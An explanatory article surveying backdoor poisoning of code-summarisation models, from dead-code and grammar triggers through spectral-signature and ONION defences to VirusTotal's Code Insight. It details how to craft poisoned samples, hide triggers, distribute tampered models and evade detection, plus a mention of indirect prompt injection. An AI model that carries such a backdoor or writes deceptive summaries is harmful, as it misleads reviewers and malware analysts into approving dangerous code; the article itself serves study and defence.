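# Poisoned code-summarisation models: how a backdoored explainer can make malicious code look safe to reviewers

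## What a code summariser does and how one can be poisoned

A code summariser is a language model that writes a plain-language description of what a piece of code does. Given a twenty-line function, it might return a single sentence such as "Computes the average of the values in a list". Programmers should write these descriptions themselves, but Shi, Wang and colleagues note in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) that in many projects the descriptions are missing, out of date or inconsistent with the code.

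Commercial tools now show machine-written summaries to reviewers, the people who decide whether code is safe. These include developers approving pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) and analysts judging suspicious files. A reviewer who trusts a false but reassuring summary may let harmful code through. The false summary could come from an ordinary model error or from an attacker who tampered with the model's training. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a summariser attacked in this way, which works normally on ordinary code but produces harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code that carries the attacker's mark.

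### Learning from functions and their descriptions

Early summarisers filled in templates or copied key terms out of the code. Later ones used neural networks and treated the task as translation from code into English, and larger models built on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, then replaced them (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*).

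A translation system learns from paired texts, and a summariser learns from functions paired with descriptions. The description usually comes from the docstring, the comment that a programmer attaches to a function to explain it. During training the model receives the function and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in the description. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the words the programmer actually wrote become more probable. In a lightly adapted version of the formula that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, give, the procedure minimises

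$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(d_n \mid c_n)$$

where $c_n$ is the $n$-th function, $d_n$ its description and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $d_n$ is true of $c_n$. A wrong description pulls on the parameters in the same way as a right one.

CodeSearchNet, a dataset used throughout the poisoning experiments, is one source of such pairs. Husain, Wu and colleagues built it from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub (*CodeSearchNet Challenge*, 2019). They took projects that at least one other project used, ranked them by stars and forks (GitHub's counts of bookmarks and copies), dropped those whose licence did not permit redistribution, and extracted functions with their docstrings from the rest. They kept only the first paragraph of each docstring, and removed descriptions of fewer than three tokens (roughly, words),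 functions of fewer than three lines, functions with "test" in their names, and near-duplicates. This left about two million pairs in six programming languages, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The Java portion, which several of the attack studies use, has 496,688 functions.

Husain and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how accurately each description fits its function, and that some comments are outdated. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) cleaned the data again for summarisation in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of benchmarks for code models. They discarded code that would not parse and descriptions that were not in English, contained web links, or were very short or very long. This left 164,923 Java pairs for training. All of these rules concern form, so a fluent English description can pass them even if it misdescribes the function.

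Since about 2022, many developers have skipped the training step and asked a general-purpose language model to summarise the code. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that elaborate prompts may do no better than a plain request. But the general model was also trained on code and text collected from similar places, so an attacker could have poisoned it during that training, which the developer writing the prompt does not see.

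### Triggers, target sentences and a worked example

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) calls a backdoor a "trojan" and divides it into an input that contains the trigger and a prediction that the attacker chose in advance. For a summariser, that prediction is the target sentence, the false summary that the attacker wants the model to write. The trigger is placed in the code but does not change what the code does. A common choice is dead code, which is code that can never run, such as the body of a condition that is always false.

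The attacker can plant the backdoor through the training data by making poisoned samples. These are training examples whose code contains the trigger and whose description the attacker has replaced with the target sentence. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned samples in the training set.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, illustrate the procedure with a small Java function that reverses a string of characters. Put into everyday words, with a placeholder for the trigger, the training example changes like this:

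```
BEFORE
Description:  Reverses the given string.
Function:     if there is no input, return it unchanged
              return the characters in reverse order

AFTER
Description:  This function is to load train data from the disk safely
Function:     [one line of dead code]
              if there is no input, return it unchanged
              return the characters in reverse order
```

The function still reverses strings, so any test of the program gives the same result as before. The new description is false, but the function is harmless. A malware scan of the training data would find nothing, because the attacker has not put any malware there yet.

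Suppose the training set contains several such samples, each built from a different function but all with the same dead line and the same sentence. Experiments in 2025 found that a few can be enough. In nearly every training example the right description depends on what the code does, but in the poisoned ones it depends only on whether the dead line is present, so the model can lower its training error on them by linking the line to the sentence. After training, it might behave as follows (the first two outputs are invented).

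| Code given to the poisoned model | Summary it writes |
|---|---|
| A function that sorts a list of names | "Sorts the names alphabetically." |
| A function that copies customer records to an outside server | "Sends customer records to a remote server." |
| The same record-copying function with the dead line added | "This function is to load train data from the disk safely" |

The second row matters as much as the third because it shows that the model can still describe dangerous code. A developer who tested it on known malicious files would get sensible answers.

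Two cautions apply to the last row. First, Wang and colleagues put their triggers into ordinary functions from CodeSearchNet, so their measurements show that the trigger overrides the description of everyday code. Extending that result to code written to cause harm is a natural extrapolation, but they did not measure it. Second, the sentence in that row is a laboratory stand-in, and a reviewer who saw a remark about training data beside a change to a billing system might well stop and look. Hussain and colleagues also describe "dynamic" targets, which slightly alter the correct output, and a false summary of that kind would presumably be harder to spot.

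Poisoning the model achieves nothing until someone submits code containing the trigger to a reviewer who uses that model. That may happen months later, and the attacker may have little control over which model the reviewer uses.

### Three ways in

An attacker needs only an account on a code-hosting site to publish poisoned code. They can submit changes to a popular project, but its maintainers must accept those changes, including the false docstrings. Or they can start a new project and inflate its popularity, for example by using the paid services Wang and colleagues describe, which create accounts to star, fork and watch a repository. Either way, the attacker must then wait for a dataset builder to collect the project, which may never happen. Wang and colleagues expect this method to produce very low poisoning rates. To poison even 1% of the Java functions in CodeSearchNet, an attacker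 would have to alter about 5,000 of them.

The best demonstration that outsiders can put chosen content into training data comes from image datasets and Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some addresses pointed to expired domains, and an attacker could have spent $60 on those domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The paper also showed that Wikipedia snapshots follow a predictable order, so a malicious edit made just before the snapshot stays in it even if moderators revert the edit minutes later. Neither attack transfers directly to CodeSearchNet, whose builders released the functions themselves rather than a list of addresses. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset.

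A more ambitious attacker could alter a whole dataset and distribute the altered copy. This too requires little access, because public datasets are free to download, and it gives the attacker exact control over the poisoning rate. The hard part is persuading a developer to train on the altered copy. Wang and colleagues consider that unlikely, citing research that found the great majority of practitioners use datasets from a few elite institutions.

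The third route is to pass on a tampered model. The attacker trains a summariser on poisoned samples, or edits the parameters of an existing one directly, and offers the result for download. This requires full access to a model's parameters, which anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model. They can then retrain it and publish the new version under a plausible name. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned in a presentation that open models make backdoor poisoning possible. Wang and colleagues set direct editing aside as rarely feasible because it needs full access, and they are surely right about companies' private models. Someone who downloads a tampered model never handles the poisoned samples, so they can't protect themselves by filtering the training data for suspicious examples.

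### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers use two rates to describe how well a backdoor works, and both come from one formula. Wang and colleagues write it, in essence, as

$$\text{Rate}(D) = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } D \text{ with } M(x) = \tau}{\text{number of inputs in } D}$$

where $M(x)$ is the summary that the poisoned model writes for code $x$, and $\tau$ is the target sentence. If $D$ is a set of functions that contain the trigger, the result is the attack success rate. If $D$ is a set of ordinary functions, it is the false trigger rate.

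In an invented example, a tester gives the model 200 functions with the trigger, and it writes the target sentence for 184 of them. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The tester then gives it 5,000 ordinary functions, and it writes the target sentence for 3 of them. The false trigger rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

Both rates are strict because they count only exact matches. If the model had written a slightly different but equally reassuring sentence for the other 16 functions, the attack success rate would still be 92%. Neither rate measures whether a human reader believed the summary. Hussain and colleagues complain that definitions vary across the literature. One study they cite uses "attack success rate" for any loss of accuracy on disturbed inputs, whether or not the attacker chose the resulting wrong answer.

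The remaining measure, BLEU-4, tracks the general quality of the summaries. It scores a generated summary by the runs of words that it shares with a human-written one. For each length $n$ from one to four, let $p_n$ be the fraction of $n$-word runs in the generated summary that also occur in the human one. Then

$$\text{BLEU-4} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of summaries that are shorter than the human one and otherwise equals 1.

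In another invented example, the programmer wrote "returns the given string in reverse order" and the model writes "returns the input string in reverse order". Six of the model's seven words match, as do four of its six two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The score is therefore $100 \times (6/7 \times 4/6 \times 2/5 \times 1/4)^{1/4}$, about 49. If the model had instead written "returns the given string in random order", which is false, the score would be about 64. BLEU-4 measures how closely the wording matches, so a summary can score well even if it gets the one important word wrong.

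Many short summaries share no four-word run with the human version, which makes $p_4$ and therefore the whole score zero, so researchers usually smooth the score. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction from $p_2$ onwards, which would raise the 49 above to 59. Shi and colleagues compared six variants of BLEU in use and found that they can give quite different results for the same summaries, so scores are comparable only if they are computed in the same way. Scoring by GPT-4 agreed with human judges better than the other automatic methods examined in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, but the backdoor studies have mostly kept using BLEU.

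### Why ordinary testing misses it

The attacker wants a high attack success rate, along with a low false trigger rate and an unchanged BLEU-4 score to keep the backdoor hidden. At a false trigger rate of 5%, the model in the invented test above would have given 250 unrelated functions the same plainly wrong description, and someone would investigate. The three false triggers in that test are easy to overlook and would barely change the average score. If those three summaries each scored 0 instead of a typical 19, the mean over 5,000 functions would fall by about 0.01.

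A poisoned summariser can score about as well on ordinary code as a clean one. Wang and colleagues recorded BLEU-4 scores of 18.3 to 19.3 for three widely used code models trained on clean data. Scores this low are normal for the task, partly because two people seldom describe a function in the same words. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, trained a clean summariser that scored 17.69, then poisoned versions of it with three kinds of trigger at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On ordinary test functions the poisoned versions scored between roughly 16.5 and 18.7, on either side of the clean model's score, while the attack success rate was 100% in every case. Shi and colleagues found that innocent choices about how to prepare the code before training can change performance by between −18% and +25%, so a developer who saw a change of one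 point would have no reason to suspect an attacker.

The way developers split their data can make poisoning harder to detect. CodeSearchNet assigns whole projects to training, validation or testing so that models aren't rewarded for memorising a project's habits. But if the only poisoned project lands in the training set, the test set contains no trigger. If the trigger does reach the test set, the poisoned model may score higher than a clean one. When Le and colleagues tested on data poisoned at the same 10% rate as the training set, the poisoned models scored about 26 and the clean model scored 17.69, because the "correct" answers now included the target sentence. A developer choosing by score would therefore have picked a poisoned model.

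### Mistakes and misleading inputs

A false summary is not in itself evidence of a backdoor, because summarisers also make ordinary mistakes. With a backdoor, an attacker has chosen the false output and can trigger it at will by adding a line to a file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's official classification of attacks on AI systems, excludes ordinary inaccuracy from the field.

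An attacker can also deceive a model that has not been poisoned by placing misleading text in its input, such as a comment claiming that the code is a routine security check. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack, indirect prompt injection, separately from backdoor poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data, only the ability to submit code that the model will read.

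Backdoor attacks and attacks on sound models can look alike to someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues note that attacks on sound models may use renamed variables or dead code, which are also common forms of backdoor trigger. A backdoor's trigger works because training or tampering set the model's parameters to respond to it, so the same line should have no special effect on a clean copy of the model. Comparing the two copies would settle most cases, but a reviewer rarely has a copy known to be clean.

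## 2020 to 2022: the first backdoors and the first filter against them

Researchers had planted backdoors in image classifiers three years before anyone published one for a language model of code. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier on pictures that included some stop signs with a small sticker, mislabelled as speed-limit signs. The classifier labelled ordinary signs correctly but labelled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

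Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, applied the idea to source code. Changing a few pixels still leaves a valid image, but a stray word will usually stop a program from compiling, and an edit that does compile may change what the program does. They hid their triggers in dead code, which avoids both problems.

### Fixed and grammar triggers

Their fixed trigger was the same line in every poisoned function, a command to print a message behind a condition that can never be true. For the grammar trigger, they wrote down a set of options, and a script chose among them at random to generate a separate line of dead code for each poisoned function. The script picked an "if" or a "while", one of five mathematical functions, a comparison, a number that made the comparison false, and either a message to print or an error to raise. Searching the dataset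 for exact copies of one of these lines would turn up few or none.

A defender cannot rely on a compiler to strip out the triggers before training. Compilers routinely delete dead code, but only when they can prove it will never run. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of a condition that requires the sine of a number to be below −2, which is impossible because a sine is never below −1. A standard industrial compiler at its highest optimisation setting failed to detect that the condition was always false, as did a much more heavyweight tool built to prove properties of Java programs.

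They call their experimental task code summarisation, but their models produced names rather than sentences. The model received the body of a function and had to predict the name its programmer had given it, such as "reverse string" for a function that reverses a string. A name is a very short summary, but the results extend to full sentences only by analogy. Le and colleagues later measured 100% success rates on sentences, which suggests that the analogy is sound.

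They attacked seq2seq models, which process code as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq models, which process paths through the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest. They trained the models on about 490,000 Java functions and 408,000 Python functions.

They also tried static targets, where the model had to answer "create entry" whatever the function did, and dynamic targets, where it had to put "new" in front of the correct name. The table gives the attack success rates for static targets at the lowest poisoning rate they tried, and for dynamic targets at the highest.

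| Target and trigger | Poisoning rate | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed | 1% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| Static, grammar | 1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| Dynamic, fixed | 10% | 69.8% | 17.7% | 65.8% |
| Dynamic, grammar | 10% | 67.9% | 17.3% | 59.0% |

The researchers were surprised that the grammar triggers worked almost as well as the fixed one. Apparently the models could learn a trigger from lines of the same kind without seeing any line twice. The lowest success rate for any static target was 78%, with code2seq on Python, a combination that predicted names poorly even without poison. On clean functions, the models poisoned at 1% scored within about a point of the clean models on F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong and missing words in the predicted name.

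Dynamic targets matter more for deceiving a reviewer than their weak results suggest. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi imagine a summariser that writes "This method is thread safe" (meaning that several parts of a program can safely run it at once) and then continues with a correct description. A reader who checked the rest of that summary against the code would find it accurate. A static target puts the same sentence into thousands of training examples, so a defender could look for it by counting repeated descriptions. In 2020 an attacker who chose the subtler dynamic target gave up reliability, because dynamic targets often failed to appear while static ones nearly always did.

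### Model-written triggers and code search

An attentive person may notice that a dead line about sines has nothing to do with the function around it. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) used a language model called CodeGPT to write triggers that fitted their context. For each function they poisoned, they picked a statement at random, gave CodeGPT the code up to and including that statement, and inserted its continuation right after. Each poisoned function therefore got its own trigger. The triggers share CodeGPT's style, but no particular line or hand-written grammar. Li and colleagues argue that the victim model learns to link that style to the attacker's answer.

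These triggers compile, but they don't have to be dead code. Li and colleagues allowed them to change what the function does, reasoning that nobody runs training examples. That is reasonable for the training data but more awkward later, when the attacker has to put a similar snippet into malicious code that must still work.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 89% and 100%. The three tasks were deciding whether a function contains a defect, deciding whether two functions do the same thing, and repairing code. None of these is summarisation, but code repair is closer to it than the other two, which need only a yes-or-no answer, because the model writes out the repaired code token by token. In code repair, the model-written triggers produced the attacker's chosen program every time.

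Li and colleagues also asked ten computer science students to rate samples, allowing about 30 seconds for each. On average, the students marked 1.41 lines as abnormal in untouched functions, 1.63 in functions with a CodeGPT trigger and 1.83 in functions with an inserted line of dead code. CodeGPT's triggers drew about half as many extra marks as the dead code. But the students also marked many normal lines, and a careful reviewer would spend more than 30 seconds on each sample.

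Other researchers poisoned code search engines, which take a description and return code, the reverse of summarising. In *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), Wan, Zhang and colleagues inserted dead logging code into Python functions whose descriptions contained a common word such as "file", so that the search model learned to link the two. They then added the same dead code to functions that had ranked halfway down the results. These functions rose on average to the top 4.43% when the search model was an older recurrent network and to the top 7.91% when it was a Transformer, but only to the top 29% with CodeBERT, which had already been trained on a large body of code. These attacks poisoned about 6% of the training set. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), Sun, Chen and colleagues instead added a short ending to one function or variable name, which lifted vulnerable code into the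 top 11%. Developers asked to pick out poisoned samples found Wan and colleagues' dead code almost without error (an F1 of 0.98 out of 1) but did much worse with the altered names (0.43).

### The spectral signature filter

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi published a defence in the same paper as their attack. They adapted it from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which presented a method for finding poisoned samples among training images.

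The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, poison included, because training makes the poison visible. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and computes its answer from that list. Because the trigger alone is enough to predict the target, training tends to amplify whatever part of the representation reflects the trigger. Tran and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images were hard to tell apart as raw pixels but separated clearly in the representations.

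Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of the $i$-th of $n$ training examples. The defender computes the average representation and subtracts it from each one, which centres the data on zero:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i), \qquad r_i = R(x_i) - \hat R$$

The next step is to find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $M$. The direction is then the top right singular vector of $M$, the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes the sum of squared projections as large as possible:

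$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i \cdot u)^2$$

Each example gets an outlier score, which is its own squared projection onto that direction:

$$s_i = (r_i \cdot v)^2$$

Finally the defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

To see why this should catch the poisoned samples, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning rate and $\Delta$ the difference between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. If $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ describe the spread within the clean and the poisoned group, the spread of the whole dataset is

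$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term exists only because the two groups have different averages, and it adds variation only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variation points roughly along $\Delta$, from the clean group towards the poisoned one. The poisoned samples then score highest because they are few, which puts the overall average close to the clean group and far from them.

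Suppose that nineteen clean examples lie near 0 along this direction and one poisoned example lies at 20. The average is 1. Each clean example is about 1 away from the average and scores about 1, while the poisoned example is 19 away and scores 19², or 361.

The same formula shows where the filter is weak. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the last term shrinks almost in proportion, and the direction of greatest variation may reflect some ordinary difference between programs instead. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

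$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. At a poisoning rate of 5% the two averages must therefore lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24. They chose the constant 6 for convenience, and the filter can succeed with less separation. But the trend is bad news for a defender facing an attacker who, as later experiments showed, needs only a few poisoned samples.

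### How many examples to remove

The scores rank the examples but do not show where the poisoned ones end. Tran and colleagues remove $1.5\,\varepsilon n$ examples, half as many again as the number they assume to be poisoned, to allow for some errors in the ranking. Take a training set of 300,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 5%. It contains 15,000 poisoned samples, and the filter removes

$$1.5 \times 0.05 \times 300{,}000 = 22{,}500$$

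Even if the ranking is perfect, 7,500 of these are clean. Losing them is a modest price, about 2.6% of the clean data.

The defender has to supply $\varepsilon$ but, as Le and colleagues point out, is unlikely to know it. The table shows how different guesses would affect the same dataset if the ranking were perfect.

| Poisoning rate the defender assumes | Examples removed | Poisoned samples left | Clean examples lost |
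|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 10,500 | 0 |
| 5% (correct) | 22,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| 10% | 45,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

After the low guess, about 3.6% of the remaining examples are poisoned, well above the 1% that was enough for static targets in 2020. A high guess is safer but discards more clean examples. The filter removes the share the defender specifies even if the dataset contains no poison, so removed examples are not evidence of an attack.

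### The filter on code

Tran and colleagues had run the filter on one image category at a time. Function names and summaries do not fall into a few categories, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi ran it on the whole dataset at once. They also found that one direction was often not enough. Dead code is a more complicated change than a coloured pixel, and its trace can spread over several directions. They therefore scored each example by the combined length of its projections onto the top ten singular vectors.

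The choice of representation mattered just as much. With simple representations, such as the average of the vectors for the individual tokens, the filter found less than 4% of the poisoned samples. It found more with the encoder output, which is the model's encoding of the whole function, and with the context vectors, which are the weighted mixtures of the input from which the model computes each word of its answer.

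With seq2seq and static targets, in all but one case the filter found at least 99.6% of the poisoned samples when it used the encoder output, and the attack success rate after retraining was zero. The exception was the grammar trigger in Java at a 1% poisoning rate, where the filter found 3.9% of the poisoned samples and the backdoor survived almost intact. With code2seq on Java and static targets, using the encoder output found only 0% to 17.6% of the poisoned samples. Using the context vectors instead found about 96% at a 5% poisoning rate, but at 1% it found only 64.5% of the samples with fixed triggers and 34.2% of those with grammar triggers.

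A backdoor can also survive the removal of most of the poisoned samples. On the Python data, at the 1% poisoning rate, the filter found 56.6% of the fixed-trigger samples using seq2seq's context vectors. After the researchers removed these and retrained the model, the attack still succeeded 98.7% of the time, no less often than before. In one code2seq experiment, the filter removed 96% of the poisoned samples, but about a thousand remained and the backdoor still worked on 31.6% of inputs with the trigger.

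In all the experiments behind these figures, the researchers gave the filter the true poisoning rate, and they could see which representation worked because they had planted the poison themselves. A defender with an unlabelled dataset has neither advantage. With the right settings, however, the filter removed the backdoor completely, and the retrained models with static targets lost little more than a point of F1 at worst. Yang and colleagues later confirmed on full-sentence summaries that the filter catches about 95% of fixed and grammar triggers, but it caught only 1.42% of triggers hidden in variable names.

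### Activation clustering and ONION

Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), also works on a network's internal numbers. It is based on the idea that a poisoned network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. For example, the network might label one picture "speed limit" because the picture shows a speed limit sign, and another because it shows a stop sign with a sticker. The method takes all the training examples with one label, records the activity of the network's last hidden layer for each, compresses the results to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters. In clean data the two clusters tend to be about the same size. If one is much smaller, it probably contains the poisoned examples.

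The first step, grouping examples by label, does not work on free text. A dataset of road signs has a handful of labels with many examples each, but most code descriptions are different from one another, so grouping by description leaves little to cluster. A defender can instead put all the code into one group, but the algorithm then returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, and they may only reflect two kinds of program. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that even with images the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on code models, it could not cleanly separate the poisoned samples, even with the fixed trigger.

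ONION, by contrast, examines the text itself. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed it for ordinary language, where early triggers were often meaningless words dropped into a sentence. It relies on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model rates a text as improbable. In the notation of *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), the suspicion score of the $i$-th word is

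$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ its perplexity without that word. Suppose a film review contains the stray letters "cf" and has a perplexity of 90, which falls to 35 without them. The letters score 55 and are probably a trigger. No one has to guess a poisoning rate, and the check also works on a single new input after the model is in use.

A line of dead code is harder to catch this way because its tokens fit together. Deleting one breaks the statement, which can make the text less probable instead of more. Li and colleagues tested ONION on datasets with a 2% poisoning rate. With dead-code triggers, it found 47% of the poisoned samples, but only 1.8% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, slightly below the 2% expected from picking at random. With CodeGPT's triggers, it found about a tenth of the poisoned samples, and only 0.4% of those it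 flagged were poisoned. It also took over four hours to check 46,680 functions because it has to recompute the perplexity for every token.

Yang and colleagues later got much better results from ONION, which found about 90% of the fixed and grammar triggers in their summarisation data at a 5% poisoning rate. That figure does not include how many clean samples ONION discarded, so it does not show whether ONION is practical for code. The two teams also used different triggers and tasks.

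Li and colleagues built their own detector, CodeDetector. It finds the tokens that most influence the suspect model's predictions, inserts each one into all the test samples, and treats it as a trigger if performance falls by 30% or more. CodeDetector found every sample poisoned with a line of dead code, although about a quarter of the samples it flagged were clean. When the triggers came from CodeGPT, the detector found only 41% of the poisoned samples, and most of the samples it flagged were clean.

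### The picture by 2022

The spectral filter's most discouraging result came from code search. Wan and colleagues ran it on their poisoned models, and it found at most 26.67% of the poisoned samples and less than 10% in five of the six tests. They attributed this to the complexity of source code. But they used only the top singular vector and one representation for each model, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had already shown that either choice can make the filter miss poisoned samples. The failure may therefore have been due more to these settings than to the filter itself.

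An attacker who controlled 1% or 2% of the training data could almost always plant a backdoor that produced a fixed answer. Even so, most of the evidence by 2022 suggested that the dead code left traces, and that a defender with suitable settings could usually find the poisoned samples, remove them and train a clean model on the rest. CodeGPT's triggers were the clearest exception, and nobody had yet tried them on a summariser.

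## 2023 to 2026: analysts and code reviewers come to rely on machine explanations

The models that researchers poisoned up to 2022 were laboratory copies, and nobody relied on their output when approving code. From 2023, machine-written explanations began to reach people making decisions about code. Malware analysts could read them beside antivirus results, and developers could read them in pull requests.

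### Code Insight at VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website that checks suspicious files with more than 70 antivirus engines and shows all their verdicts. In April 2023 it added Code Insight, which used a Google language model to explain in plain words what a file's code does (VirusTotal, 2023). At first it covered only some files written in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows. The model received the code but not the engines' verdicts, so its explanation worked as a second opinion.

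The launch announcement gave examples of that opinion contradicting the engines. No engine had flagged one script, but Code Insight detected that it stole users' credentials. Nine engines had flagged another as malicious, but Code Insight's summary showed that it only installed Postman CLI, a tool for programmers. VirusTotal presented the second case as a benefit, since false alarms waste analysts' time. But an attacker with a poisoned summariser would also want an analyst to dismiss the engines' warnings after reading a reassuring summary.

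VirusTotal warned from the start that the model could misjudge a file and that an analyst had to weigh its output against other information. VirusTotal's *VT Code Insight* (2023), a Q&A from May of that year, gives one reason. Code that downloads and runs a file could belong to an ordinary installer or to malware. The code alone often doesn't show which, and the model sometimes made a wrong assumption. VirusTotal said that Code Insight did not replace detection tools or analysts, and compared it to an extremely productive junior analyst.

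People began trying to confuse Code Insight with prompt injection and other tricks as soon as VirusTotal announced it. By May 2023 VirusTotal had seen many such attempts, but had not seen malware use these tricks in real attacks. The attempts were meant to mislead a sound model through its input, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone had tried to poison one.

The May update also shortened the displayed explanation to its first sentences unless the user expanded the report, so a false opening sentence would be most of what a hurried analyst saw. Users of VirusTotal's Intelligence service could also search the explanations, for example to find every file that Code Insight had described as a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. A keylogger with a false summary would be missing from those results, and the analyst might never learn that the file existed.

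### The test on Apple programs

By 2025 Code Insight used Google's Gemini models and could handle compiled programs, which are much harder to explain than scripts. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) explains that the full code of a compiled program can be too long even for a model that accepts a million tokens, so the system picks out the most informative parts. These include the points where the program starts, the outside functions it uses, readable text and summaries of selected functions. Gemini then writes its explanation from this digest in a single step.

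On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Apple program files it received for the first time that day. Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67.

Some of the disagreements were false alarms by the engines. Manual review confirmed that Microsoft's engine had wrongly flagged 30 files, and Microsoft corrected its detection rules on 31 October. Another engine, ClamAV, had flagged three more under a policy against cracked software, although they did nothing inherently malicious. Conversely, Code Insight flagged nearly 100 files that every engine had passed. Many of these were adware, licence-key generators or game cheats, which are suspicious but not clearly malware.

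At least two were serious. One was a Mac program that downloaded a script from a remote server, ran it and sent local data back. No engine flagged it on the day it arrived. Three flagged it nine days later, and eleven by 28 October. The other was an add-on for iPhones that showed a fake login screen to steal Adobe passwords, and no engine had flagged it by 3 November. In both cases a human expert confirmed what Code Insight had written.

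The test gives no error rate, because Quintero and colleagues do not report how many of the 164 verdicts were wrong or how much malware both Code Insight and the engines missed. They do describe one mistake in detail. It involved a component of Hopper, a decompiler, which is a tool that turns compiled programs back into something like source code. The component keeps a connection open, exchanges structured messages and responds to commands. Code Insight described all this correctly but labelled the component, a legitimate server, as malicious, because malware under an attacker's remote control behaves in much the same way.

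An analyst who knew Hopper could have corrected that verdict by reading the description. A backdoor would prevent this by falsifying the description itself.

VirusTotal receives more than two million files a day and wants Code Insight to analyse all of them. Quintero and colleagues say even large operations used to examine fewer than 1% of new files by hand. If VirusTotal reaches its goal, nearly all of the explanations will describe files no person has studied closely.

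### MALSIGHT and MalParse

Research papers describe how such explanations are produced in more detail than VirusTotal's posts do. *MALSIGHT* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a summariser for malware that analysts have only in compiled form. A decompiler turns such a program into pseudocode, which is long and usually lacks the original names. In one of the paper's examples, 20 lines of source code became 117 lines of pseudocode, with a meaningless label in place of the function's name.

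MALSIGHT first works out which functions call which. It starts with the innermost ones and passes each summary up to the function that makes the call, much as a human analyst would. It also searches GitHub for important system calls and pieces of text, and adds short notes about them. A fine-tuned version of CodeT5+, a family of open-weight code models, then writes the summary. Wang and colleagues later used CodeT5+ as one of their three targets for backdoor attacks.

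The model was fine-tuned first on 89,609 functions of malware source code from 2,289 GitHub repositories, and then on 96,835 functions of harmless pseudocode. Anyone can post malware on GitHub, so an attacker could have slipped a trigger into the first set. But most of its functions had no usable comments, so another language model wrote the descriptions and five experts helped to review and refine them. The attacker therefore could not have attached the target sentence simply by writing a false docstring. Using a tampered copy of CodeT5+ as the starting model would have got around this protection, although the fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor.

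To test MALSIGHT on real malware, Lu and colleagues picked 79 important functions from ten samples. Ten people rated each summary as unusable (0), partly usable (0.5) or usable (1). Scaled to 100, the average rating was 59.87. The five most experienced raters averaged 58.14 and the two beginners 64.73. Two people are too few to prove anything, but the readers least able to check a summary may plausibly be the easiest to satisfy. One summary correctly stated that a function connected to a server but did not identify the server as malicious, because nothing in the code revealed it.

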